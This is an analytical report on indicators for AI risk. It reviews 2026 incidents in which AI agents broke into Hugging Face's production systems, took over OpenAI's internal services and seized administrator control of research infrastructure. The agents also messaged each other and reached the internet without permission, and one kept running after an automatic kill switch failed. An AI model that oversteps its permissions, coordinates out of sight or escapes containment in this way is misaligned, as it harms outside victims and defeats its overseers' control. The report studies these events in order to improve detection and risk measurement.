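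The rate is less clear for the attack on Hugging Face. METR reports that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents and that about 700 joined the attack, which gives a rate between 0.7% and 7%. But among 533 agents that had already spent hours on the message board, more than 90% joined. Once one agent had found a way in, the others could copy it, so they were no longer independent opportunities for harm.

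The 8.2% figure is still useful for judging how dangerous testing itself is. Many of the 2026 cases occurred during tests, and an evaluator planning another thousand runs with open internet access should expect problems. But the institute has no comparable earlier result, so its test cannot show whether the danger was rising. The closest available evidence of a trend is OpenAI's later comparison, in which Sol often attacked surrounding security systems and Astra never did.

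### Which thresholds the models had crossed

Capability thresholds gave a public warning before the attack. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, five months earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also High. These designations were reason to expect that OpenAI's models could do real damage.

But Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, according to METR. The rest used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report describes this model as comparable in scale to Sol but gives no capability level for it. Tracking only the capability levels of released models would therefore have missed the model that most of the agents used.

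A threshold tied mainly to release also fit the danger poorly, because the attack happened during internal testing. Neither model was designated Critical, so the framework's strictest development requirements did not apply.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels were even less informative about these events because they don't cover cybersecurity, so readers could not use them to compare the risk of a break-in by Mythos 5 with the risk of one by Sol.

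The attack may have provided evidence about a capability threshold before a formal designation did. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents successfully attacked hardened production systems without human direction, which resembles part of its definition of the Critical level. It did not announce until 7 August that Astra, a different model that it says was not involved in the attack, might have reached that level.

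The internal model was not necessarily Critical, because hundreds of agents shared discoveries. METR judged that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a long run. A test of one agent can therefore underestimate what a group can do. Thresholds for agents that may work together should include tests of groups, even when the developer intends to run each agent separately.

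Knowing what a model can do also doesn't explain why it acted as it did. Scientific American quotes a researcher, Mitchell, who objects to calling the agents rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, replies that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. These views are compatible, because the test gave the models the aim of hacking something and their propensities helped determine which targets they chose.

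### How much the agents could reach

The internal model had no customers, and only a few OpenAI staff used it for research. Yet OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Counting these agents would have given a much better warning than counting users.

A list of the agents' permissions would have helped less, because it would have understated what they could reach. OpenAI allowed them to install software from an internal service but not to use the internet directly or communicate with one another. They still reached Hugging Face's production systems, its private code and accounts on other outside services. Later in July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Supporters of measuring capability first cite this gap between permitted and actual access as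 an objection to relying on exposure.

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, by contrast, a permission list would have shown the exposure clearly. The institute had given the agents open internet access from the start, so they did not break out of their test environment. It admits that it did not reconsider this decision quickly enough as models improved. Checking whether every run still needed open access would have been enough, without any new measuring technique.

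OpenAI reduced exposure quickly after the attack by blocking outgoing network access for the affected research systems on 20 July. In September it also paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. An exposure measure would show a large improvement at each step, even though the models' propensities had not changed. The improvement would last only as long as the restrictions, unless OpenAI fixed something else before lifting them.

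### How long it took to notice

OpenAI's records contained warnings well before the attack. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents that had taken over an internal service the day before. Staff investigated, connected the activity to ExploitGym, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service failed, responders found the takeover and shut the service down, but cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

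These were the most useful kind of near miss because they shared a cause with the later attack. Like BP with its overfilled towers, OpenAI had evidence of the specific danger but did not act on it strongly enough. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

They also show why a detection time needs a precise definition. Counted from 26 June, OpenAI's detection time is one day if it ends at the first alert, and nine days if it ends when responders recognised that agents had taken over the service. A company that reports the time to first alert could truthfully claim fast detection even if its staff still misunderstood what they had detected.

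The table uses a stricter definition for the main attack, stopping the detection clock when OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

| Episode | Start to detection | Detection to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | 3 days to shut down nearly all copies of the main model |
| UK AI Security Institute test, from 25 July | 3 days | About 1 hour |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | 15 minutes | About 2½ hours |

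Hugging Face, the victim, responded faster than OpenAI. It cut off the agents on 13 July, about two and a half days after they entered its systems and before it knew whose they were. A measure based only on the developer's response would have excluded this protection.

In the September case, an agent contacted an outside chatbot despite OpenAI's new restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued until engineers stopped it by hand. Containment took up most of the time, whereas in July most of it had gone to detection.

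The fall from nine days to 15 minutes is encouraging, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But three episodes at two organisations are too few to establish a trend. The figures also exclude episodes that nobody has found yet, and Anthropic's January case went undetected for about eight months. Tests with planted faults would give a fairer comparison.

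Another indicator should measure how long it takes the victim to find out. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal. During such a delay, the agency cannot check its records or warn anyone affected, even if the developer has already stopped the AI agent.

### One score or several

By September, the indicators were mixed. The number of known cases had risen and OpenAI had designated a model Critical, but its agents had less access and its monitors seemed faster. Some organisations already publish scores that merge many measures of AI safety, and these results could be combined in the same way.

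The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies in areas such as risk assessment and governance. The institute combines these grades into an overall grade for each company. Concordia AI, a research organisation based in Beijing, monitors risk by giving each model a risk index based on benchmarks of dangerous capability and of safety.

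After the July attack, the experts could give OpenAI a lower grade for its security practices, but Sol's benchmark results would stay the same because Sol itself had not changed. Neither approach could have rated the internal research model in advance using public information alone. The grade is more useful for deciding whether to trust a company, and the risk index for choosing between models, so an average of the two would not suit either decision.

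Merging indicators into an index also requires weights, which can determine whether the index rises or falls. Suppose an index has two parts, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater safety. Between July and September, the incident score falls from 80 to 40 as more cases come to light, while the detection score rises from 70 to 100 as monitoring improves.

| Weight on incidents | Weight on detection | July | September | Apparent trend |
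|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75 | 70 | Less safe |
| 25% | 75% | 72.5 | 85 | Safer |

Nothing about the company differs between the two rows. If w is the weight on incidents, the change in the index is

−40w + 30(1 − w),

which is negative when w is above 3/7, or about 43%, and positive when it is below. More generally, if one part improves and another gets worse, somebody can choose weights that produce either trend. The weights cannot reverse the direction only when every part moves the same way.

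Choosing the scale can have the same effect. The detection scores above come from the real times of nine days and 15 minutes, on a scale where 30 days scores 0 and instant detection scores 100. A logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold improvement the same number of points, is equally reasonable. If 30 days scores 0 and one minute scores 100 on that scale, the detection score rises from about 11 to 75. With the weights still equal, the index now rises from about 46 to 57, so the company appears safer.

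Someone choosing between two suppliers may still need a single score, but they should fix its weights and scales in advance. Separate indicators are better for managing risk. After 20 September, OpenAI's engineers needed to know that the alarm had worked and the kill switch had not, and an average of the two would have hidden both facts.
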